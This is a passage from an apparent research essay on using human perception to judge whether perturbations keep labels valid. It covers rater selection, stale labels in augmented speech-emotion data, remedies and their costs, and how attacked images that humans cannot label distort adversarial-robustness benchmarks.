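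A majority vote can conceal such differences or exaggerate them. Suppose 95 of 100 people read a digit as 3, and after some blur only 55 do. The majority label is still "3", so the blur counts as harmless in the change rate, although at least 40 people changed their answer. If another digit goes from 51 votes for "3" to 49, its label changes because two people changed their answer. Comparing the full split of answers before and after avoids both errors.

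### Who the raters are

Most of the evidence comes from a narrow range of people. Veerabadran and colleagues ran their online experiments only with participants in North America and did not record their age or sex. Reznik and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 50 who lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. The workers who judged the emotional speech clips were a similar group. The raters for *SCOOTER* had a median age of 29 and included a disproportionate number of South Africans.

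Nationality probably matters little for recognizing a dog, but language and custom matter more when they define the label. Changing the pitch pattern of a syllable can turn one Mandarin word into another, while an English speaker hears the same syllable in a different tone of voice. Many Europeans write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, which an American may read as a 7, so smudging the upstroke could change the label for only one of them. A shared language isn't always necessary, though. Dutch students were able to judge Italian speech in babble.

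The viewer's expertise also affects whether a perturbation is perception-retaining, and its effect depends on the choice of labels. A blur that hides the difference between two breeds of retriever is perception-retaining for most of us, who would say "dog" with or without the blur, but perception-altering for a breeder who has to name the breed.

Researchers also shape the population when they exclude people. Wei and colleagues began with 400 participants and dropped 154 because of their answers on check trials. Fazlija and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a color-vision test, because color-blind people might miss the recoloring. That makes sense for testing whether an attack is noticeable, but a standard meant to describe the public would then leave out people whose answers might differ. Some of those who failed weren't color-blind and had just not paid attention.

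### How researchers ask

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the distinction between competence and performance from the study of language and child development. Competence is what someone knows, and performance is what they do when a task calls for that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, so their clumsiness hides what they know. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines often mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference in understanding.

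Whether people notice a perturbation depends partly on the display. Some adversarial changes are too small to alter any value on an ordinary 8-bit screen, so the screen shows the original picture. A viewer's report of no difference then reflects the limits of the screen rather than those of human perception. People's judgments also depend on which answers they are allowed to give. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people patterns that networks had confidently labeled as objects. People would not call a striped pattern a crossword puzzle unprompted, but when they had to choose from a short list of labels, they tended to agree with the network.

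In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed the significance of this agreement, reporting that it was weak and varied greatly across people and images. It fell to near chance once they controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answer options. People could often guess from a color or rough texture when only one option fitted. A forced choice in a robustness test can therefore produce a label that no one really perceives, so every rater should be able to answer "none of these".

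Firestone wants to know whether people and machines process images alike, so it makes sense to give both the same handicaps, such as a brief glimpse. A tester who needs correct labels should instead choose conditions that suit what the label describes. If it describes the object in a photograph, raters should get a good screen and plenty of time, since a spider mistaken for a snake at a glance is still a spider. If it describes how a voice comes across on the phone, raters should hear it once, over a phone line, as callers do.

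Testers' own perception isn't a reliable standard. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn that researchers' human point of view can bias how they interpret such comparisons. Testers have usually also seen the unperturbed original, which may affect how they perceive the altered version. Nor should they assume that people would get everything right. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

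### Stating the population and the conditions

Someone defending the perceptual standard could accept all of this and reply that it needs only a stated population and stated conditions. We don't give up on measuring the boiling point of water because it depends on air pressure. We state the pressure. I think this reply mostly succeeds, though it asks for more detail than most of the studies so far have reported. A usable statement would cover:

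- who the raters are, including their language, age, relevant expertise, and eyesight or hearing, and whom the researchers excluded
- what the raters see or hear, on what equipment, for how long, and whether they also get the original
- the exact question and the permitted answers
- how many people judge each item, and how the researchers combine their answers
- how often people change their answer when nothing has changed
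- how the researchers chose the items, and the largest change rate they would accept

The length of the session belongs there too because people, unlike algorithms, get tired, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out.

For emotional speech, researchers might report: "Adults in Britain who speak English as a first language heard each clip once, through headphones, without the original. Five people rated each clip. Steady rain at 10 dB changed the majority's valence label in fewer than 5% of randomly chosen clips, after allowing for how often the label changes when people rate a clean clip twice." This is clumsier than "rain is perception-retaining", but another team could test it by repeating the study.

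A small study with human raters is inexpensive, which weakens cost as a reason for not running one. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that one of their studies, in which 50 people each rate 100 pictures, costs about £215, including pay for people who fail the checks. Asking for labels instead of realness ratings shouldn't cost much more. The total rises when a developer tests many perturbations, strengths and groups of people.

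Even a carefully stated result about human perception covers only the kind of items that the raters judged. If rain rarely changes what raters hear in randomly chosen clips, that doesn't show it left perception unchanged in a clip that a tester picked out of thousands because its rain fooled a model. If two populations hear the same altered clip differently, describing both precisely won't produce a single correct answer. The developer of a voice assistant for Britain and India would need raters from both countries. Where those raters disagreed, the developer would have to decide whose label counts or accept either one from the model.

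## Old labels on altered data

Developers who augment a dataset normally skip the listening study and give every altered copy the same label as its original. People would no longer give some of the copies those labels, but the model learns from them as if they were correct.

### How a sob becomes a wrong lesson

Take a clip from IEMOCAP that listeners rated 3.0 for valence, which makes it "mid".

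1. A developer mixes in a sob and saves the result as a new clip.
2. The software copies the label, so the new clip is also "mid".
3. Listeners would rate the new clip about 2.6, which is "low", because "low" runs up to 2.75.
4. If the model answers "low" during training, the software counts this as an error and adjusts the model to make "mid" more likely.
5. After thousands of such corrections, a sob barely affects the model's answer.

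The drop of 0.4 points comes from the revised paper by Jaiswal and Mower Provost, who report that a sob lowered valence by an average of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Machine-learning models cope fairly well with random mistakes in their labels, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose 1,000 labels are each wrong by 0.4 points and each is equally likely to be too high or too low. The average error will typically be about 0.01 points. If all 1,000 are too high by 0.4, the average error is 0.4, and adding more labels with the same error won't reduce it. Sobs cause a mostly consistent error like this, because they leave the old labels too positive far more often than too negative.

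The paper doesn't make clear whether the 0.20 is an average over all the sobbing clips or just over the fifth in which most listeners heard a change. If it covers just that fifth, the average error over all sobbing clips is only about 0.08 points, though adding more sobbing clips won't reduce it.

Mixing several noises doesn't balance the errors either. In the revised results, faster speech, slower speech, higher pitch, lower pitch and sobs all reduced valence on average, and only laughter raised it. A dataset augmented with all six would therefore have labels that are too positive overall.

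### Counting stale labels

The share of stale labels in a training set depends on how much of the set has each noise and how often that noise changes what people perceive:

stale share = share of the set with the noise × change rate × share of changes that cross a label boundary

Suppose a fifth of a training set is slowed speech, which had a change rate of 28% on one of the two emotion scales. If every change crossed a boundary between labels, 0.20 × 0.28 = 5.6% of the labels on that scale would be out of date. But a clip whose rating drops from 3.9 to 3.5 still counts as "high". If half the changes stay within the same label, 2.8% of the labels would be out of date.

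A model can probably tolerate 2.8% of its labels being wrong, but these errors are all in the slowed clips, where 14% of the labels are wrong, or 28% without the allowance for boundaries. Slowed clips are also easy to tell from ordinary ones, so a model can learn a separate, wrong rule for them without losing much accuracy on the rest.

Combining noises could make more of the old labels wrong. If slowing a clip changes the label people perceive 28% of the time, raising its pitch changes it 22% of the time, and the two effects are independent, doing both would change it about 44% of the time (1 − 0.72 × 0.78). The effects may not be independent, and the listening study didn't test combinations.

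The formula also relies on majority votes, which can hide a change in how listeners divide. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) proved that when developers keep the old labels, the share of wrong labels is at least the average distance between the old and new splits over the dataset, minus a small allowance for chance. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the splits. If a sob turns an 80–20 split between "mid" and "low" into 55–45, the distance is (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.25. With 10,000 items, the allowance is about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

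Dong and colleagues studied adversarial training, which also keeps the old labels. They trained a network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with adversarial changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. After a while, further training made its test results worse, a common symptom of wrong labels. Random noise of up to 80 levels caused no such decline. They suggest that the adversarial changes distort the true labels and the random noise doesn't. That fits the evidence from human vision, but they didn't confirm it by asking people to label the altered pictures.

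Augmentation also repeats labeling errors already in the data, so making ten copies of a mislabeled clip adds ten more mislabeled clips. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, derive conditions under which augmentation helps or harms when some labels are wrong and conclude that it amplifies uncertainty during training.

### What developers do now

Changes in speed and pitch remain standard in speech emotion recognition. In *EmoNet*, Khalid, Yamin and Tariq (2026) apply one or two random alterations to each training clip, such as changing the speed by up to 15% or the pitch by up to two semitones, and describe no relabeling. *EmoAugNet* changes speed by 10% and sometimes adds noise to clips after changing their speed or pitch. *A Novel Hybrid Deep Learning Technique for Speech Emotion Detection* (2025) uses speed factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the last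 of which is slower than anything in the listening study. All three papers exceed the 5% limit that Jaiswal and Mower Provost recommend.

*Toward Efficient Speech Emotion Recognition via Spectral Learning and Attention* (2025) shifts the pitch of the audio by four semitones and describes this as "preserving its other characteristics". *SpectroFusion-ViT* (2026) also shifts pitch by four semitones in one of its alterations, but leaves its test clips unaltered. Raising a voice by four semitones multiplies its pitch by 1.26, close to the factor of 1.25 in Jaiswal and Mower Provost's results table. If that table gives the right factor, people heard a different emotion in 22% of the clips raised by that amount on one scale and 7% on the other.

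The labels in Khalid and colleagues' three collections record the emotion the actor was playing, so they still hold after the recordings are altered. *EmoAugNet* uses IEMOCAP, whose labels come from listeners, so its labels are more likely to be wrong after alteration, even though its speed changes are milder.

Background noise can also make old labels unreliable if it is loud enough. *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation for Speech Enhancement and Robust Emotion Recognition* (2025) adds babble to clips from MSP-Podcast, whose labels also come from listeners, and tests at signal-to-noise ratios down to −5 dB. Babble that loud made emotions much harder to recognize for the Dutch students who judged Italian speech, so some of the old labels probably no longer match what listeners would hear in the noisy clips.

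A method that searches for harmful noise could increase the number of stale labels. *MetricAug* (2023) measures which levels of distortion most reduce an emotion model's performance and adds more of them to the next round of training. This is sensible when the drop comes from the model's errors. But the method could also select distortions that change the emotion listeners hear, because a model that correctly predicts the new emotion scores worse against the old label.

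### Did training on noise really help?

Jaiswal and Mower Provost tested what happens to two kinds of model when the training and test data include perception-altering noises. The conventional network processes measurements of how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies. The end-to-end model, wav2vec 2.0, takes the raw recording and has already been trained on a large amount of other speech. Each model labeled the activation or valence of IEMOCAP clips as low, mid or high, and the test clips always came from speakers who weren't in the training data.

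The scores are unweighted average recall. Recall is the share of the clips with a given label that the model identifies correctly, and averaging it over the three labels gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Guessing scores 0.33. On clean speech, the conventional network scored 0.67 for activation and 0.59 for valence. Its scores on noisy speech were:

| Training data | Activation, all noises | Activation, retaining only | Valence, all noises | Valence, retaining only |
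|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Speech with other noises | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Speech with the same noises | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The network trained on clean speech did worse when the test included perception-altering noises. Training it on the same noises as in the test raised its score almost to the level it reached on clean speech. Jaiswal and Mower Provost kept the training sets the same size, so adding noises didn't increase the amount of training data.

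They argue that this improvement is only apparent, because a model that learns to ignore a sob is scored as correct for matching a label that may no longer fit the altered data.

The same comparison for the end-to-end model contains a probable misprint. After training on clean speech, its listed scores with all noises are 0.70 for activation and 0.63 for valence, the same as on clean speech. With only perception-retaining noises, they are 0.53 and 0.45. If these figures were correct, adding sobs and pitch changes would have cancelled out all the damage from the other noises, which is hard to believe. Jaiswal repeats the figures in her thesis. The scores after training on the same noises look more plausible and follow the conventional network's pattern. For activation, they are 0.67 with all noises and 0.62 with only perception-retaining ones.

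#### Are the change rates large enough?

Old labels can't be the main reason for the low scores after clean training. Across the eight perception-altering settings in the listening study, listeners' labels changed for an average of 18% of clips on one scale and 9% on the other. A model that matched listeners perfectly would still agree with the old labels on at least 82% of these clips. The network scored far lower, at 0.40 with all noises, so most of its disagreements with the old labels were real errors.

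We can estimate how it did on the perception-altering noises alone. Let *w* be their share of the test. If the network's score on the perception-retaining noises is the same in both tests, then

score with all noises = *w* × score on altering noises + (1 − *w*) × score on retaining noises

The paper doesn't give *w*, so the table below tries three values for activation.

| Altering noises' share of the test | Implied score, clean training | Implied score, same-noise training |
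|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The 31% assumes that each of the 26 noise settings counts equally, which is reasonable because the published scores for perception-retaining noises match a plain average of their 18 settings. But equal weighting implies that the network trained on clean speech scored 0.18 on the perception-altering noises, below the 0.33 it would have scored by always answering "mid". Either the perception-altering noises made up more than half of the test or some of the published figures are wrong.

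If the share is 60%, the smallest that avoids a score below chance, at most 11% of the test labels are stale on one scale and 6% on the other. Suppose half of the changes cross a label boundary, and on those clips the trained network predicts the old label 70% of the time and the new one 15% of the time. Replacing the old labels with new ones would then lower its score by about 3 points on one scale and 1.5 on the other. The gaps were larger, at 6 points for activation and 7 for valence.

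So stale labels could account for perhaps a quarter to a half of the gap. If the true change rates were twice the measured rates, stale labels could account for nearly all of the gap on one scale. The true rates could be that high, because the study's checks pushed unsure workers toward answering "same". But the measured rates don't support calling the whole improvement false.

A simpler explanation covers the rest. Slower speech and higher pitch leave the voice easy to hear, so a network trained on them can learn to allow for them. Loud noise and echo destroy some of the evidence, which training can't recover. Even after training on echo, the conventional network scored only 0.53 for activation. The middle row of the results fits this explanation, because the advantage of including perception-altering noises disappears when the network is trained only on other kinds of noise. Jaiswal and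 Mower Provost suggest that the model learns to separate out the noises that stand out most. Separating them out gives the right answer for the roughly 80% of altered clips whose labels still hold.

Someone could settle much of this with the paper's data by training one model with perception-altering noises and the old labels and another without those noises, then scoring both against what the workers heard. The paper doesn't report such a comparison.

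### The price of each remedy

Suppose a developer has 10,000 copies with added sobs, and 2,000 of them have stale labels. The costs below assume that three people judge each clip, that each judgment takes 20 seconds, and that each person earns $9.45 an hour, the rate in the listening study.

| Remedy | Cost | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop all the copies | Nothing | Loses 8,000 good labels and all training on sobs |
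| Relabel every copy | About $1,600 | Little, until the developer makes new copies |
| Relabel 300 and adjust the rest | About $50 | Right on average, but wrong for many individual clips |
| Lower the confidence of every label | Nothing | The labels are still too positive on average |
| Detect sobs and set those clips aside | Building a detector | Four out of five warnings are unnecessary |

The easiest remedy is to leave out the noise, as Jaiswal and Mower Provost recommend. Researchers in neighboring fields have reached the same conclusion. To create more recordings of people with a basic command of a second language, *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025) hid short stretches of time and bands of frequency. It did not change the recordings' speed, because speed is one of the signs of how well someone speaks.

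A milder version is to keep the noise but limit its strength. *Beyond Words* (2025), which classifies interjections, limits speed changes to 14% and pitch changes to 2.4 semitones so that the labels stay valid. The idea is good, but someone has to find the right limits. For emotional speech, this would mean testing several speeds and pitches on listeners, as Hu and colleagues did with frost and blur in photographs.

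Relabeling every copy costs less than researchers tend to assume, at least for a fixed dataset. Relabeling ten noisy copies of every IEMOCAP utterance would cost about $16,000 on the same assumptions. But many developers don't have a fixed dataset, because their software makes new random alterations on every pass through the data. Khalid and colleagues train on 3,304 clips for up to 80 passes in the main phase alone, which could produce about 264,000 different versions, and training the next model would require labeling a new set.

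A sob detector is more useful after training than during it. Developers already know which of their own copies contain a sob, so they need a detector only for incoming recordings with noises they didn't add. Only about one in five clips sounds different to listeners, and even a perfect sob detector can't identify which ones.

#### Relabeling a sample

Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, tested whether human labels for a sample of altered pictures make a better model. Mixup is a form of augmentation that blends two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportions:

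new picture = λ × picture A + (1 − λ) × picture B

new label = λ × label A + (1 − λ) × label B

With λ = 0.75, a picture that is three-quarters truck and one-quarter dog gets the label "75% truck, 25% dog". The formula assumes that perception changes in proportion to the pixels. To check this, Collins and colleagues showed 81 people 2,070 blends of CIFAR-10 pictures. They told participants which two classes were in each blend and asked them to estimate the proportions and rate their confidence.

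People's estimates followed an S-shaped curve. On average, they were close to even for evenly mixed blends, but as the mix became less even, they moved toward the dominant class faster than the formula does. Estimates for individual pictures could be far from the curve, and people judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird.

Collins and colleagues then trained networks on 7,000 ordinary pictures and the 2,070 blends, changing only the blends' labels. They measured the mismatch between each network's probabilities and the labels that many people had given to ordinary pictures.

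| Labels for the blends | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| No blends used | 2.02 |
| Mixup formula | 1.65 |
| People's estimates | 1.78 |
| People's estimates, adjusted for their confidence | 1.48 |

The plain human labels appear to have done worse than the formula, although the margins of error overlap. Adjusting them for confidence made them clearly better, probably because the S-shaped curve pushes labels toward certainty, so a network trained on them makes overconfident predictions, and the adjustment restores the uncertainty. Relabeling altered clips should therefore involve either asking people how sure they are or using enough people for their disagreement to show.

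Collins and colleagues considered it infeasible to have people relabel every blend that mixup produces, so they fitted a curve to people's estimates for each pair of classes and used the curves to label new blends automatically. These labels did no better than the formula's, with a mismatch of 1.16 against 1.15. The curves left out people's confidence, which was the part that had helped.

A similar method might work better for sobs, because the old labels are wrong in a known direction. If raters change 20% of a sample of "mid" clips to "low" after a sob is added, the developer could label every "mid" clip with an added sob "80% mid, 20% low". With a sample of 300 clips, the margin of error on the 20% is about 4.5 percentage points. Many individual labels would still be imprecise, but the labels would no longer be too positive on average.

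#### Softer labels without asking anyone

Developers can also make labels less certain without collecting any ratings. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) lowers the confidence of a picture's label as the distortion gets stronger, on the grounds that people, too, become less accurate as more of an object disappears. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, tried this with more kinds of distortion. One of their formulas, for pictures with part of the image erased, is

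confidence = 1 − (erased share)² × (1 − 1 ÷ number of classes)

With ten classes, a picture that is half erased gets a confidence of 1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.775, and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.225.

This generally improved accuracy when training used a single kind of distortion, such as erasing or noise, and the benefit grew with the amount erased. The benefit disappeared when training used a standard mix of 14 transformations. People's accuracy had been measured for some of these, but setting the confidence to match it still gave 80.16% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 80.20% with ordinary labels. A more aggressive formula made the model less robust, lowering its accuracy on corrupted pictures from the TinyImageNet collection from 31.02% to 26.42%.

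Even where it works, this method suits pictures that have become hard to recognize better than clips that now convey something else, because it divides the lost confidence equally among the other labels. A sobbing clip might go from "mid" to "80% mid, 10% low, 10% high", although hardly anyone would hear the sob as cheerful. The label's average valence is unchanged, so it is still too positive.

Labels based on listeners' votes can at least be adjusted in the right direction when clips are altered. Listeners often disagree even about clean speech. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* scores the disagreement about each MSP-Podcast clip from 0, when all raters agree, to 1, when their votes are evenly spread over the emotions. A fifth of the training clips score above 0.6. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues trained on all the votes in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions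 Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (2025). They also made new clips by joining or overlapping a clip of a common emotion with one of a rare emotion, and labelled each new clip with the average of the two clips' votes.

The mixed clips raised average precision on rare emotions from 0.301 to 0.336, but overall accuracy fell from 53.82% to 53.42%. Nobody listened to the mixtures to check the averaged labels. If an angry man interrupts a contented woman, listeners may well call the whole clip angry, just as people saw an even blend of a bird and a cat as a bird.

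A model could also do the relabeling. Dong and colleagues replace the old labels with the probabilities from an adversarially trained network, adjusted to reduce the expected error, and report better results across several datasets and models. These new labels can stand for human perception only if the network's probabilities resemble people's answers. In the hybrid-picture experiment by Reznik and colleagues, adversarially trained networks agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another.

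#### Changing the label on purpose

All of these remedies treat a changed label as damage. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) changed labels deliberately. They paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that a negative review became positive, or the reverse, while altering as little as possible. A worker might replace "one of the worst ever scenes" with "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raise the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers checked every rewrite, rejected about 2%, and gave the rest their new labels.

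They trained several models on original reviews, revised reviews or both. The table gives the accuracy of two of them, a small network trained from scratch (Bi-LSTM) and BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
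| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same number of reviews. Replacing half of the originals with rewrites raised accuracy on revised reviews by 32 percentage points for the Bi-LSTM and 9 for BERT, but lowered BERT's accuracy on the originals by 1.7 points. The rewrites help because each original and its rewrite share most of their words but have opposite labels, so the model has to rely on the words that differ. Simple models trained on the original reviews had treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one.

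Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each rewrite, which took about five minutes. They paid $0.15 for each check of their other dataset, which consisted of sentence pairs. The whole study cost $10,778.

The equivalent for emotional speech would be to add sobs, keep the clips in which listeners hear a new emotion, and relabel them with that emotion. Paired with their originals, these clips would teach a model when a sob changes the perceived emotion. The same clips do the harm when they keep their old labels. But a writer can aim for a particular label, while adding a sob changes the perceived emotion in only about one clip in five. To get 1,000 clips with a new label, a developer would have to test about 5,000, at a cost of roughly $800.

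## How the choice of perturbations changes reported robustness

Stale labels distort test results as well as training, because the ordinary test counts a change in the model's answer as a failure even when people's answer changes too. The risk is greatest in tests that search for a perturbation that changes the model's answer, because those changes are the ones that can be wrongly counted as failures. Researchers report the results as robust accuracy or as an attack success rate, the share of items for which the search finds such a perturbation.

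### Searching for a noise that changes the answer

Jaiswal and Mower Provost ran such a search on emotion models. It can give a model clips and read its answers, but it has no access to the model's inner workings. For each clip, it works roughly like this:

1. Pick one random noise from each category, such as rain or echo.
2. Add each noise in turn, just strongly enough to lower the signal-to-noise ratio by 1 dB, and stop if the model's answer changes.
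3. If nothing works, repeat with a drop of 5 dB and then 10 dB. When a noise works, look for the smallest drop that still changes the answer.
4. Give up when the noises or the permitted tries run out.

They ran the search once with all noises and once with only the perception-retaining ones. These are the success rates for activation:

| Tries allowed | Conventional network, all noises | Conventional network, retaining only | End-to-end model, all noises | End-to-end model, retaining only |
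|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

When the search was limited to five tries, the conventional network looked robust on 71% of clips with all noises and on 82% with only perception-retaining ones. With unlimited tries, the gap shrank to three percentage points, so for this network the perception-altering noises mostly helped the search succeed sooner. For valence, the search's success rate after five tries was 0.11 with either set of noises.

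These figures are rough. The end-to-end model's rate with all noises falls from 0.33 to 0.28 when the search gets ten more tries. Extra tries can't make a search less successful, so the random choice of noises must change the results by several percentage points.

Some figures in the paper's text also differ from those in its table. The text says five tries succeeded 48.5% of the time with all noises and 35% with perception-retaining ones, but no five-try rate for either set in the table is above 33%. For echo alone, the introduction gives a success rate of almost 65%, which is higher than any rate in the table, while the analysis gives 24%. The paper consistently finds that perception-altering noises help the search, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

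Even if the table is right, dropping whole categories of noise to get from 0.29 to 0.18 removes real failures along with the wrongly counted ones. Suppose all 11 extra points come from perception-altering noises, and listeners would relabel a fifth of those clips, about the rate for sobs. Then only about two of the points are wrongly counted as failures. The other nine are real failures, in which the model changed its answer and listeners wouldn't. Listeners might relabel more than a fifth if the model tends to change its answer on the same clips as they do, but they never heard the clips that the search found.

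The 10 dB limit doesn't ensure that a perturbation retains perception either. Jaiswal and Mower Provost chose it so that people wouldn't judge the clips to be contaminated, but they describe the measure as the ratio between the power of the original clip and that of the altered one. If we take that description literally, a 10 dB drop would mean noise with nine times the power of the voice, which listeners would easily notice. Changing the pitch barely affects a clip's power, so the limit would allow almost any shift.

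### When a search chooses the settings

A type of noise can preserve human perception on average but alter it at the settings a search selects. Echo counts as perception-retaining because it changed the emotion listeners heard in at most 4% of clips, across a mixture of room sizes and strengths. When restricted to echo, the search for a room and strength that would change the conventional network's answer succeeded on 33% of clips within five tries.

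Suppose 95% of echo settings never change what listeners hear, while the harshest 5%, such as the echo of an empty swimming pool, change it 80% of the time. The average change rate is then 4%. If half the clips the search returns have a harsh setting, the change rate among all the returned clips is 40%. We don't know whether this happened, but the average from the listening study doesn't rule it out.

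An experiment with pictures shows that selection can have this effect. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, used an image generator to make new pictures of a particular object, such as one long-eared corgi, that a classifier would mistake for something else. They made ten candidates for each combination of object and wrong answer, then picked one using either a cautious method, which preferred candidates that only just fooled the classifier, or an aggressive method, which preferred those that fooled it most convincingly.

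Both methods fooled the classifier 97.8% of the time. Five annotators voted on whether each picture still showed the same item as the original. They rejected 3.5% of the cautious picks and 11.9% of the aggressive ones, so choosing the most convincing attacks more than tripled the share they rejected.

### The 727 invalid images

Tests on photographs usually rely on a norm bound to keep the label unchanged. The usual test for CIFAR-10 is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with a bound of 8 brightness levels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked whether people would still give the attacked images their original labels (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024).

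After training more than 200 networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, researchers projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computing power anyone used. Their best network reached 73.71%, up from a previous record of 71.07%, and misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. The projected limit led them to wonder whether the attack had made some of those images impossible to label correctly.

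Three members of the research team and GPT-4, now an old model, sorted the 2,629 attacked images into the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the unaltered versions. On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, while GPT-4 did so for 44%.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. A single unsure answer wasn't enough, because a guess among ten classes is right a tenth of the time. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 invalid.

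The invalid images were either deceptive or ambiguous. In a deceptive image, the attack created something that looks like another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attacked horse looks like a dog. About 284 of the invalid images (39%) were deceptive. The rest were ambiguous, meaning they showed no clear object.

The standard test counts a network's changed answer to a deceptive image as an error even though the change is correct, and ambiguous images have no correct answer.

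Leaving out the invalid images changes the score to

7,371 ÷ (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 ÷ 9,273 = 79.49%

That is 5.8 points higher than the original score, more than twice the margin by which the network beat the previous record.

However, the correction doesn't bring the network much closer to people. If people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right, they average 90.46% on all the images and 96.46% on the valid ones, about 17 points above the network in both cases. A reader who assumed that people would score 100% on the standard test would put the gap at 26 points.

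#### How far to trust the count

The rule is lenient toward ambiguous images. If an attacked image of a horse looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each judge picks one at random, at least two of the four will answer "horse" 69% of the time, and the image will count as valid. GPT-4's weak performance can't have inflated the number of invalid images, because under this rule its vote can only help an image count as valid.

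In another respect the rule is too strict, because it doesn't require that people could label the image before the attack. The 2,629 images include 632 test images that the network misclassified without any attack. People averaged roughly 85–89% accuracy on the unaltered versions. Some of the 727 images may therefore have been too hard from the start. Removing them from the test could still be reasonable, but the attack wouldn't be what made them hard.

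Also, only three people judged the images, and all of them worked with the researchers, knew CIFAR-10 and knew that the images had been attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

They also note that the human score of 90.46% is close to the 90% limit they projected for networks. The match is suggestive but could be a coincidence, because the human score comes from images designed to fool one network whose robust accuracy is 74%, while the projection is for networks far better than any that exist.

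### A different set for every model

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the images that AutoAttack can make invalid from the benchmark. But AutoAttack designs new changes for each network, so a horse image that it made look like a dog when attacking their network may still clearly show a horse when it attacks another.

Weaker networks probably produce fewer invalid images, because the changes that swayed people in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues were those designed with an adversarially trained network. Suppose a weak network classifies 5,000 of the 10,000 attacked images correctly, and its 5,000 errors include all 727 images on the list, though people can still recognize those 727. Removing them would delete real failures and raise the network's score from 50% to 53.9%.

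The standard test becomes less accurate as networks improve, because more of the successful attacks on them also change what people see. Fort (2025) reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that attacks within the usual bound of 8 levels made a strong classifier mistake a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. When Fort showed the two pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible answers, the audience made the same mistakes. We can't judge how common this is from two chosen pictures and a short list, though the count of deceptive images suggests that it isn't rare.

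Fort mainly examines an attack that accidentally broke the norm bound. Another team had reported that this attack reduced the accuracy of an earlier version of the classifier to near zero. The team's code ran the attack in up to 20 rounds and applied the limit of 8 levels in each round, but it measured each change from the previous round's picture instead of from the original. The total change grew to about 16 levels after two rounds and 24 after three, and could reach 160. The team acknowledged the mistake.

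With the bound enforced, Fort measured an accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. The comparison isn't exact because he tested a stronger version of the classifier. Still, a change of 160 levels can obscure a picture with noise, and a model's failure to recognize it is then weak evidence of poor robustness.

Other attacks do not change the correct label. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested a geometric-mask attack on larger photographs from ten classes. It reports that six people with no time limit were more than 93% accurate at every difficulty level, while the accuracy of most of the models tested often fell sharply from the easy level onward. Since people could still recognize the masked images, most of the models' errors must come from the models and not from the masks hiding the class.

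### Judging every attacked image

Each attack produces its own images, so the surest approach is to have people label the images the attack found. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) included this step in their test in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*. They altered the internal values of an image generator, which can reshape an object or darken the sky, and allowed larger and larger changes until a classifier gave a wrong answer chosen in advance. The classifier labelled one altered image of a volcano "goldfish", although it still looked like a volcano.

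Five people judged the pictures. They first looked at the unperturbed picture and chose one of four descriptions:

- it shows the intended label
- it shows something else
- it is unclear what it shows
- it isn't an image of anything meaningful

A picture was excluded if a majority of people didn't see the intended label in the original. This typically removed 53 of 192 pictures, so that problems already present in the originals were not attributed to the attack. The people who had seen the intended label in the original then judged the perturbed copy in the same way.

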